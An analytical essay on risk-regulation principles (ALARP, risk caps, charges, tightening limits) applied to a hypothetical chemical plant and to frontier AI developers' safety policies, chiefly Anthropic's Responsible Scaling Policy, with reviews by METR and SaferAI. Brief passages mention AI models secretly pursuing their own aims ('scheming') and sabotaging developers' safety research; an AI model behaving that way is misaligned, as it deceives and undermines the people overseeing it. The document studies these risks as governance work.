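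Underestimating the price of a catastrophe also does more harm than overestimating it. If a catastrophe would really cost £10 trillion, an operator that assumes £1 trillion stays at the cap, for a net loss of £800 million a year. An operator that assumes £100 trillion stops at 1 in 100 million and still produces a net gain of £1.9 million. A regulator who is unsure about L can therefore choose a high figure without needing an accurate one. But if a catastrophe would really cost £100 billion and the regulator insists on £10 trillion, society forgoes about £170 million a year.

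### When the loss has no upper bound

Choosing a high figure doesn't help if the loss is infinite, as some people would say of human extinction. Then kL is also infinite, while V′(p) is finite at every risk above zero, so the operator must keep reducing risk until it closes.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which raised this problem for AI, suggests that ALARP eases it, because the owner of a risk may go ahead once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works only if the owner has already treated the catastrophe as a finite loss or left it out of the comparison, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

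The duty does have one advantage over expected value here. In Smith's example of a doctor choosing among three drugs, expected value rates all three as equally terrible if death is infinitely bad. Under the duty, the doctor weighs each reduction in risk against the burden of achieving it, so she has to use the safest drug. She would also have to keep looking for a safer one, however long the patient waited.

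If the loss is infinite, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) becomes "as low as possible", an older principle that, as Ale and colleagues point out, ultimately means never starting the activity. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act asked developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objects that in practice a vaguely defined "state of the art" would then determine how much risk society bears, and suggests ALARP as a compromise.

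A very large finite loss has much the same effect as an infinite one. If the loss L were £10,000 trillion, the operator would have to reduce its risk to 1 in a trillion, and its benefit at that level of risk would be £20,000 a year.

### Good practice in place of a price

Most companies meet the duty by following relevant good practice, so they don't need to know L.

An accepted standard still implies a price for a catastrophe. If an industry in the operator's position settled on a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would be acting as if a catastrophe cost about £3.2 trillion (with k at 1). But people can often agree on a safety measure without agreeing on that price. At the chemical plant, design B is worth its cost if an explosion would do more than £12.5 billion of damage, so an engineer who expects £20 billion and one who expects £200 billion will both choose B.

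New technologies, including AI, have little good practice to draw on. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2018), in *The practical value of a life*, note that the more novel a proposal is, the less history there is for judging how likely or how bad an accident would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that many industries combine an upper limit with ALARP, and that the duty may keep companies reducing risk. But as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes, the most advanced AI systems lack the established standards from which engineers elsewhere derive their safety requirements. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, find that AI risk management relies mainly on companies governing themselves. A regulator that started from the industry's current practice would therefore largely be adopting the developers' own view of how much safety is enough.

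*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that ALARP could be too strict for a new technology, too lax, or both. It can be too strict because it requires a company to keep reducing risks that people already find acceptable, and too lax because there may be no practicable way to reduce a risk to a level they would accept. Bowles (2003) points out in *ALARP Evaluation*, a paper about dams, that an ALARP comparison needs an identifiable option for reducing the risk. A developer that knows of no further safeguards has nothing to compare, and could meet the duty while running a very high risk.

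The UK model addresses this by treating a risk above the upper line as unacceptable even if nobody knows how to reduce it. But this only works if someone can estimate the risk well enough to tell which side of the line it is on. Limiting the risk from a new technology therefore depends more on the cap, at a time when the estimates needed to apply it are least reliable.

### Who judges, and with what numbers

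The dutyholder is the first to judge its own risk, and it has an interest in the answer. Ale and colleagues say the management of a hazardous plant is in a "no risk, only profit situation". Workers and neighbours bear the physical danger, while managers can expect to face no consequences after an accident if they can argue that the risk was ALARP. In the operator's example, one convenient assumption is enough to defeat the duty. If k is 1, the operator can justify staying at the cap by putting the cost of a catastrophe at £1 trillion instead of £10 trillion.

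Ale and colleagues write that the duty presupposes a "powerful, well-informed and challenging regulator" and warn that under pressure it can come to mean "As Large As Regulators Allow". A regulator could reduce the problem by setting L itself, and it could also pay someone to argue the other side. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that regulators review both an AI developer's argument that its system is safe and a "risk case" from independent experts.

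*Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether a risk case is useful alongside a safety case. That probably depends on whether the independent experts can see the developer's data.

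Another objection to the duty is that nobody can measure very small probabilities, but a cap has the same problem. The problem is slightly less serious for the duty, because engineers often know how much a safeguard reduces a risk even if they don't know the risk itself.

Suppose a backup valve would prevent nine out of ten explosions, and an explosion would cost £10 trillion. The valve is worth £9 million a year if the present risk is 1 in a million a year, and £900 million a year if it is 1 in 10,000. A valve that costs £5 million a year passes the test in both cases, so the company has to buy it whichever estimate is right. If the valve costs £100 million a year, whether the company has to buy it depends on which estimate is right.

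The disproportion factor also helps when the operator underestimates its risk. If its risk estimates are all ten times too low, a factor of 10 corrects for this exactly.

The ALARP duty may not be enough when someone is trying to cause the catastrophe. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) points out that engineers can follow the ALARP process, use their expert judgement and still badly underestimate a risk because of an intelligent adversary. For example, records of accidental valve failures are little help in estimating how often a valve would fail through sabotage.

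### Expected value under another name

Some critics think the duty is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with a more reassuring name. The title *ALARP and CBA all in the same game* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2015) suggests the same. In a later summary of the paper, Ale and colleagues say that ALARP expresses an ethical view but gives decision-makers no usable rule, because nobody has defined "disproportional" or specified how to determine the costs and the risk.

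Once a company supplies the missing numbers, the duty closely resembles maximising expected value. With a fixed disproportion factor k, the company stops reducing risk at the same point as if it maximised expected value and counted each catastrophe k times. A £1 trillion catastrophe with a factor of 10 gives the same stopping point as a £10 trillion catastrophe with a factor of 1. Arithmetically, the gross disproportion test is still a balance of costs and benefits, with the benefits multiplied by k, though HSE would reply that the test demands more than such a balance.

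The differences are in the upper line, the priority given to good practice and the burden of proof, rather than in the calculation. If k also rises with the risk, as HSE suggests, no single price for a catastrophe gives the same result.

Whether the resemblance is a fault depends on why someone wanted a cap. It is an advantage for someone worried that operators will use up the allowed risk, because an operator that maximised expected value in the £10 trillion case would run a hundredth of the risk the cap allows. It is a serious fault for someone who objects to pricing lives at all, as Ale and colleagues do. They argue that cost-benefit calculations make lives look cheap and so tend to make risking them acceptable.

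Their own account of the Enschede explosion partly supports the opposite view. The fireworks company changed hands for €1.2 million in 1998. They calculate that buying and closing it then would have cost the city about €55,000 for each life saved. That figure depends on hindsight, but because the accident cost €500 million, buying the company would have been worthwhile if the chance of an explosion was more than about 1 in 400. Ale and colleagues say that cost per life never came up. A crude calculation might have helped the residents more than refusing to put a price on their lives. The company's duty might not have prompted that calculation, though, because buying and closing the business was an option for the city.

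### Other ways to keep risk below the cap

The simplest alternative for a regulator that doubts the duty is a stricter cap. If the regulator cuts the cap to 1 in 100,000, the operator will still use all the risk allowed, for a benefit of £63 million a year. With a £10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is £100 million, so the net loss is £37 million. That is far better than losing £800 million, but still worse than closing the plant. If a catastrophe would cost only £100 billion, the stricter cap reduces the net gain from £190 million to £62 million.

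The regulator could instead keep the limit at 1 in 10,000 and require operators to aim for a target of 1 in 100,000, much as American fishery rules put a buffer between the catch that counts as overfishing and the catch managers may allow. A maximiser will treat the target as the new cap, so the benefit and expected loss are the same as under the stricter cap. The gap between target and limit makes honest mistakes less likely to breach the limit. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 3, as in the earlier example, an operator that aims exactly at the limit will exceed it half the time, compared with about 2% of the time for one that aims at a tenth of the limit.

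### Charging for risk

With a charge, the operator pays L multiplied by its probability of catastrophe every year. If L is £10 trillion, it pays £10 million for each one-in-a-million of risk. It will choose a risk of 1 in a million, earn £20 million and pay £10 million. This is the expected-value optimum, and the regulator can reach it without knowing the operator's benefit curve. If a new process makes risk more profitable, the operator adjusts by itself.

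The charge depends on L as heavily as the duty does. It also gives every operator a reason to understate its risk, because each one-in-a-million of hidden risk saves it £10 million a year. Under a cap, an operator that is comfortably below the limit gains nothing by hiding risk.

An operator pays the charge before any accident, so the charge affects even companies that could not pay for the damage afterwards. It may also affect very large companies more than the prospect of a lawsuit does. Ale and colleagues observe that Union Carbide was worth considerably more when it merged with Dow in 2001 than in 1984, the year of the disaster at its plant in Bhopal. A company's value can rise for many reasons in 17 years, so this is weak evidence that the disaster cost Union Carbide little, but it suggests that a company can be financially healthy after a catastrophe.

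### Giving up a little benefit for a lot of safety

Under a near-tie rule, the operator finds the most profitable option within the cap, then takes the least risky option that is almost as profitable. This works very well at the chemical plant. Design B earns 1% less than design A and carries a ninth of the risk, so a rule that allowed even a 1% loss of profit would require B.

The rule works badly when benefit rises smoothly with risk. The operator's best permitted benefit is £200 million. The least risky option within 10% of that earns £180 million at a risk of 8.1 in 100,000, which is only 19% below the cap. Widening the margin to 50% lowers the benefit to £100 million and the risk to 75% below the cap. To reduce the risk to 1 in a million, the operator would have to give up 90% of its benefit, which is too much to count as a near tie.

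The rule's result also depends on which options are considered. A company that wanted to build design A could avoid drawing up design B. An inspector who reapplied the 10% rule every year, starting from the previous year's choice, would push the operator's risk down to 1 in a million in about 22 years and then continue to lower it.

### A limit that tightens with the size of the disaster

The Dutch limit for disasters with many victims accounts for severity. According to Ale and colleagues, accidents that kill N or more people may happen with a frequency of at most

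F = 10⁻³/N² per year.

The Dutch limit allows an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 people once in 10 million years. For 50 deaths the limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than HSE's 1 in 5,000. *Safety Cases* similarly recommends that AI regulators tolerate only very low levels of risk for the most catastrophic outcomes.

A limit that falls with the square of the loss happens to suit the operator's example, where the optimal risk falls in the same way. If the regulator allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 for a £1 trillion catastrophe, the same rule would allow 1 in a million for a £10 trillion catastrophe, which is the optimum. With a different benefit curve, the limit would no longer match the optimum. Like a limit on conditional value at risk, this is still a cap, and a maximiser will take all the risk it allows.

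The Dutch formula requires a count of deaths instead of a price for each one, so it should be easier to agree on. But it gives little guidance about the worst cases. It would permit an accident that killed 8 billion people once in about 60 billion trillion years, and no one could ever show that an activity met that limit.

### What each remedy requires someone to know

The table applies each rule to the operator, with the cap of 1 in 10,000 still in force. Where a rule uses the cost of a catastrophe, the regulator is assumed to know that cost.

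| Rule | Risk chosen if a catastrophe costs £10 trillion | Net gain at £10 trillion (£ million a year) | Net gain at £100 billion (£ million a year) | What the rule needs besides the operator's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 1 in 10,000 | −800 | 190 | Nothing |
| Cap ten times stricter | 1 in 100,000 | −37 | 62 | Nothing |
| Target at a tenth of the limit | 1 in 100,000 | −37 | 62 | The usual size of errors |
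| Least risky option within 10% of the best | 8.1 in 100,000 | −630 | 172 | The benefit of each option |
| Least risky option within 50% of the best | 2.5 in 100,000 | −150 | 97.5 | The benefit of each option |
| Limit that falls with the square of the loss | 1 in a million | 10 | 190 | The size of the loss |
| Charge of L | 1 in a million | 10 | 190 | The cost of a catastrophe |
| ALARP duty with k at 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1.9 | 190 | The cost of a catastrophe and of each safety measure |

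The rules that do well in both cases all require an estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. If nobody can provide one, a regulator can still combine a cap with a near-tie rule. Apart from the check against the cap, the near-tie rule requires only a ranking of the options by risk, which engineers can often supply even when they can't defend a probability. It would catch cases like design A, where a company takes a large risk for a small gain.

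People who can't agree on the cost of a catastrophe can often agree on a minimum. Suppose the true cost is £10 trillion, but experts agree only that it is at least £3 trillion. A charge based on £3 trillion would lead the operator to cut its risk to 1.1 in 100,000, and the net loss would shrink from £800 million a year to £44 million. A charge based on £500 billion would change nothing, because it is below the shadow price of the cap. The regulator can't tell whether an agreed minimum is high enough without knowing how much the operator gains from risk at the cap, and the operator has little reason to reveal this.

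## Whether AI developers' thresholds invite risk to rise to the line

AI developers have mostly avoided putting a price on a catastrophe or stating an acceptable probability of one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they could define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

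Companies differ over what happens at the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's 2025 policy as a set of tripwires that can lead to decisions such as "do not release" or "stop development". They describe OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 policies as ladders. Under a ladder policy, a company may continue past a threshold once it has the safeguards required at that level.

A tripwire bars a company from releasing a model above a capability threshold, so it works more like a cap than a ladder does. If more capable models earn more money, the company's most profitable permitted model is just below the threshold, or at least scores just below it in tests. A ladder lets the company cross the threshold if it adds new safeguards. The company has a reason to stay just below only if those safeguards cost more than the extra capability is worth. Otherwise it will cross the threshold, and the remaining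 risk depends on how good the safeguards have to be.

### What Anthropic requires of itself

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. For each, Anthropic recommends a standard for the whole industry and separately describes its own plans.

| Threshold: the AI could... | Standard recommended for the industry | What Anthropic plans for itself |
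|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Expects to meet the standard, without a guarantee |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of these weapons | The same for all attackers, including well-funded teams | Extends its existing protections to more uses |
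| Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely | The AI will not commit such sabotage | Expects to meet the standard, without a guarantee |
| Automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress | No significant help even to state-backed attackers or company insiders, and no dangerous goals in the AI | Sets research, security and monitoring goals, without a guarantee |

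None of these standards is stated as a probability. A developer has to make a "strong argument" that its model meets them. The standards don't specify how much more likely a catastrophe must become before the increase is significant, so a company can't aim for 90% of the limit. But whoever judges the argument has a good deal of freedom, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

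Anthropic also promises less where the stakes are higher. It expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons but doesn't say the same about new ones, which it defines as weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. British regulators, by contrast, require a company to sacrifice more as the risk grows. Anthropic explains that one company can't promise to meet some of these standards alone. It argues that if it paused to build safeguards and its rivals didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

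Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that estimates the residual risk from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it. This goes further than a cap alone, which would not require Anthropic to consider benefits or to justify risks below the limit. But Anthropic has to compare total benefits with total risk, which is an easier test than asking whether each further reduction in risk is worth the money and effort it would take.

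Suppose an explosion at the invented chemical plant would do £20 billion of damage. Design A then has an expected loss of £1.8 million a year and earns £101 million, so its benefits easily justify its risk. A company that had to justify design A as a whole could build it, but the "reasonably practicable" duty would require design B, because B's extra safety is worth more than the profit the company would give up.

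### Promises to keep improving

Three parts of Anthropic's policy could push risk lower once a model has met the relevant standard. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for better safeguards. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will grade its progress publicly and try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

Anthropic also promises to keep using the safeguards it describes in each Risk Report, or to report any changes. It says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. These commitments discourage the company from quietly removing a safeguard when risk seems to be below the threshold. They do less to prevent what the plant did with its better relief valve, since a company can keep every safeguard and still use up the gain in safety by building a more powerful model.

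Anthropic comes closest to the British duty in its promise about safeguards that competitors already use. If a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match or exceed it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This resembles HSE's rule on relevant good practice, except that HSE tells a company to adopt good practice before it carries on, and then to consider what else it could do. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover a cheap safeguard that no rival has tried. It also doesn't cover one that would cost Anthropic twice what it cost the rival, even if the harm prevented were worth a hundred times the cost.

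### How risk can climb between thresholds

A ladder can let risk drift upwards even if nobody is trying to use up an allowance. Suppose that a model without safeguards would carry a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe when it reached one threshold, and a 1 in 1,000 chance when it reached the next. The safeguards required at the lower threshold would prevent nine out of ten catastrophes. (These figures are invented.)

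Just below the lower threshold, the company needs no special safeguards and the risk is 1 in 10,000. When the company crosses that threshold and adds the required safeguards, the risk falls to 1 in 100,000. Its models then keep improving while the required safeguards stay the same, so the risk rises back to 1 in 10,000 just before the next threshold. If the next set of safeguards is good enough, the risk drops again and then starts rising as before.

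The company in this example wanted capability, and the risk rose as a side effect. A duty to keep reducing risk would apply the whole time capability was increasing. If safeguards that prevented 99 out of 100 catastrophes cost only slightly more, the company would have to adopt them early, and the risk just before the next threshold would be 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Setting thresholds closer together would also help, because the risk could grow less before the next set of safeguards applied. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, before the one for automated research.

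Another remedy is to act well before the threshold. Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped this figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It replaced the figure with a requirement to show that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. Since the right size was uncertain, setting a generous figure seems better than setting none.

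Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still relied mostly on thresholds. The company could deploy a model if it was far enough below the next threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. If those safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic promised to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels". The 2026 policy improves on this in one respect by requiring Anthropic to discuss the overall risk as well as the residual risk from each kind of threat. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers usually judged each risk separately and gave no rule for adding them up, so a model could pass every test and still be too dangerous overall.

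### Measuring risk against rivals

Developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk that already exists. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies measure this against different baselines, including what people can do without AI, their own previous models and competitors' models.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure in some cases. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, withholding a new one may prevent little harm. A chemical plant's operator can't make this argument, because the risk of an explosion at another plant doesn't reduce the danger to people living near this one.

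The argument that a rival is equally risky also fails for some AI risks. A terrorist may need only one helpful model, so a second adds less danger than the first. But if two companies each run an AI that might sabotage its own developer's safety research, the two hazards are separate, and neither reduces the other.

Even where comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense, the allowed risk can also rise with each release. Suppose each new model may add up to 10% to the risk from the most dangerous model already available. After 20 releases that use the whole allowance, the risk is 6.7 times what it was at the start. If two companies take turns and each compares its new model with the other's latest, they reach that level after ten releases each. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. European transport regulators use a stricter comparison, under which a new system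 may carry no more risk than the best existing one. That would stop the growth in this example, though the total risk could still rise as companies released more models.

Anthropic's rules for marginal risk make this drift easier to notice. The company promises to say so when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must also publish how it compares with competitors, what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report, though they could still approve every increase in risk.

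### When a competitor loosens the rule

Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend on what its competitors do. Its policy has included an appendix on competitors since *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. Under the July version, the promises apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. So if its closest rival is four months behind, the promise guarantees a delay of at most about four months, even if the safety work would take longer.

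Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its overall protection matches or exceeds theirs. The promise doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't make such an argument.

Suppose three companies all adopted that second promise. If all three had strong safeguards, each would have to match the others, and the arrangement could last. If one company's safeguards fell behind, the promise would no longer bind the other two. They could keep their safeguards anyway, but they would be under pressure to save time, and once they weakened them, the promise would not require any of the three to restore strong safeguards.

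A firm that promised to wait whatever its rivals did would avoid this problem, but it might have to stop development while the others continued. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to acceptable levels of absolute risk regardless of what other developers did. The company says the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers pull ahead, had not happened when it changed the policy. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

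Anthropic (2026) described the February rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. I agree with them about honesty. Still, a paper mill can't raise the limit in its own permit on the grounds that it expects a competitor to pollute, and the rewrite is evidence that a company can loosen a voluntary limit before anyone reaches it.

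### The European safety margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to define criteria for accepting risk.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, these criteria must include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the company assesses it. The assessment may miss something, for example because testers failed to draw out everything the model could do. And safeguards may work less well than expected if users find a way around them. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left out this margin.

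Such a margin, like the buffer in American fisheries, protects against honest mistakes but gives a company no reason to reduce risk below the new, lower line.

A safety margin is also difficult to set when risk is described in words. The code lets companies describe risk with a number, a matrix or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". A company whose limit is 1 in 10,000 a year can keep a tenfold margin by aiming for 1 in 100,000, but if the limit is "critical", nobody can say how much room a rating of "moderate" leaves.

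If a risk is unacceptable, the developer should add safeguards and reassess the risk, stop deploying the model, or recall it. This process ends when the risk becomes acceptable. The AI Act may give regulators slightly more grounds to require safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that the Act calls for measures proportionate to the risk, taking severity and probability into account. A regulator could use this to demand a cheap safeguard for a model that already meets its criteria, but a company could also cite it when refusing an expensive one.

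### How independent reviewers grade the policies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, graded the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

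| Part of the policy | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. Several companies also judged their risk against competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken together.

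These scores describe what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague policy could do badly. Stelling and colleagues say they checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good, and that some scores were a matter of judgement. Their benchmark also comes from a paper led by a member of their own group, Siméon Campos. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced. I wouldn't read much into the gaps between companies, but the method is unlikely to explain the low scores on risk tolerance, because no company reached even a quarter of the marks.

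Stelling and colleagues object that a company with no stated risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts. Outsiders can't see what that tolerance is or notice when it changes.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. A prosecutor could check a published limit of 1 in 10,000 more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". Penalties for missing voluntary targets could therefore lead companies to choose vaguer, easier ones, unless the law also specifies what the policy must contain.

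### Why the thresholds may not work like a cap

There are good reasons to doubt that AI developers are using up a risk allowance. They don't usually publish a probability of catastrophe, so they have no number to aim for. They also don't treat capability thresholds as a budget. A developer wants to get past the next threshold, whereas the plant company stopped when it reached its cap.

Companies also sometimes build safeguards before a threshold forces them to. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months before its deadline. It built an automated system and compared the results with those of the bug bounties it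 had run between April and September.

Anthropic planned better internal testing as one of its measures for the automated-research threshold, and completed that work about five weeks before saying it had reached the threshold. An operator that does nothing until the rule requires it would not have acted this early. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and finding weaknesses lowers the risk only if somebody fixes them. One completed goal also doesn't show whether the company turned down other cheap measures.

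Safeguard standards resemble a cap more closely than capability thresholds do. Once a company has shown that its protections are good enough, it can spend the next million pounds on further protection or on a better model. It can sell the better model, but it gets no credit under the standard for further protection. The company therefore has the same incentive as the operator in the earlier example, even though nobody has written down ε.

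### A threshold that moved before a company met it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had its first serious test in 2026. Under the July policy, the company meets this threshold if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so models that normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure would have to improve 81-fold.

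Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision excluded cases in which AI dramatically speeds up research but something else slows it enough that overall progress stays steady or falls. Anthropic excluded them because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself.

The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to meet, and the company made the change while approaching that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the new policy took effect, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

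Anthropic then announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes two versions of the prospectus for the company's planned stock market flotation. In the earlier one, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the version filed on 10 November, it said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

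Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The difference could matter, because the policy attaches several duties to "highly capable" *models*. For example, Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and leaves out information an outsider would need to assess the risk. If the company as a whole has crossed the line but no model has, it isn't clear to me that this duty applies yet.

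A company determined to stay below the line would hardly have made that announcement. Anthropic made it without waiting for proof from its current models, and despite the July revision. But if METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic was about four months late. Any delay could reflect an honest disagreement, because METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

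Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers' thresholds invite risk to rise to the line. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that the company's public August report "overall understates" how much its work was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

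When a threshold is based on the speed of research, the evidence that would let the public check whether a company has crossed it may also help rivals cross it. A paper mill, by contrast, can publish its discharges without helping others pollute. One answer is to let an independent body see all the evidence and report only its verdict, much as METR did, but then the public has to trust that body.

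METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason. On 12 September, during METR's review, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. His call fits the company's argument that no developer can realistically slow down alone. It fits equally well with Anthropic benefiting from speed and wanting its competitors to slow down, so I don't think it tells us much about the company's motives.

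Anthropic crossed its threshold, as its policy allows, and says it can't guarantee that its models will be safe beyond that point. Whether the risk then rises depends on safeguards the company chooses itself. All this suggests that the main weakness of tiered thresholds may not be that models cluster just below them.

### Adding a duty to keep going

As a partial remedy, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace how a model could cause harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. The company would base its decisions mainly on these capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use on their own.

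This would tie the thresholds to actual harm. But if a company chose safeguards that only just kept the estimated risk under the limit, it would be using up the allowed risk by design. The paper partly guards against this by saying that risk limits should inform decisions but never be the only basis for them. It treats ALARP as another possible test and leaves open how much weight the cost of safeguards should get. It also warns that a risk limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

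*Clear, Compelling Arguments* is more favourable to ALARP. It proposes that developers record how they dealt with each hazard, from choosing the training data to monitoring the model in use. The person responsible for the remaining risk would then decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

One of its examples is a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, used to reduce "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. They reported cutting the rate from more than 10% to less than 1%. Under a 5% cap, the developer could stop there, or even use a weaker version of the method if that made the model more useful. Under ALARP, it would have to consider whether another measure could lower the remaining rate at a reasonable cost, and justify a decision not to try.

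The timing of that question matters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes most AI safety arguments for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. By then, the remaining options may be a filter on the model's answers or an expensive new training run. A developer that asked earlier might have removed some dangerous material from the training data for much less. If regulators applied ALARP only at release, a company that ignored safety until the end could truthfully say that the better options had become grossly disproportionate.

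A regulator would also have to decide how to count the cost of delay. Under HSE's rule for oil platforms, a company counts little more than the interest on its delayed income, but an AI developer may never recover the sales it loses by delaying a model. Suppose a model would earn £100 million a month until a rival made it obsolete on a fixed date. A month's delay would cost the developer £100 million, whereas a month's interest on that sum at 3.5% a year is about £0.3 million. If the developer could count the whole £100 million, the duty would require far less of it, especially when competition was fierce.

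The cost would be much lower if every developer had to meet the same duty. If they all waited a month, rival models would arrive a month later too, and each company would lose little more than a month's interest. This is a strong reason to put the duty in law instead of adding it to one company's policy. Anthropic says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make safety arguments and whether those arguments were good enough.

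Some criticisms of ALARP would apply even then. Ziosi and colleagues regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that nobody can quantify, and decisions about AI largely fit that description. Applying the duty requires either a rough price for a catastrophe or a body of good practice to use instead, and AI has neither. Without a regulator to challenge companies' judgments, "reasonably practicable" might also become another phrase like "as appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues found companies using to keep their options open.

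Their peer ceiling does offer a starting point for good practice. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score three times the median, and it could hardly call those commitments impracticable when competitors had already made them. But a written commitment may not work as a safeguard, so a regulator would have to find out which commitments reduce risk before requiring the rest of the industry to adopt them.
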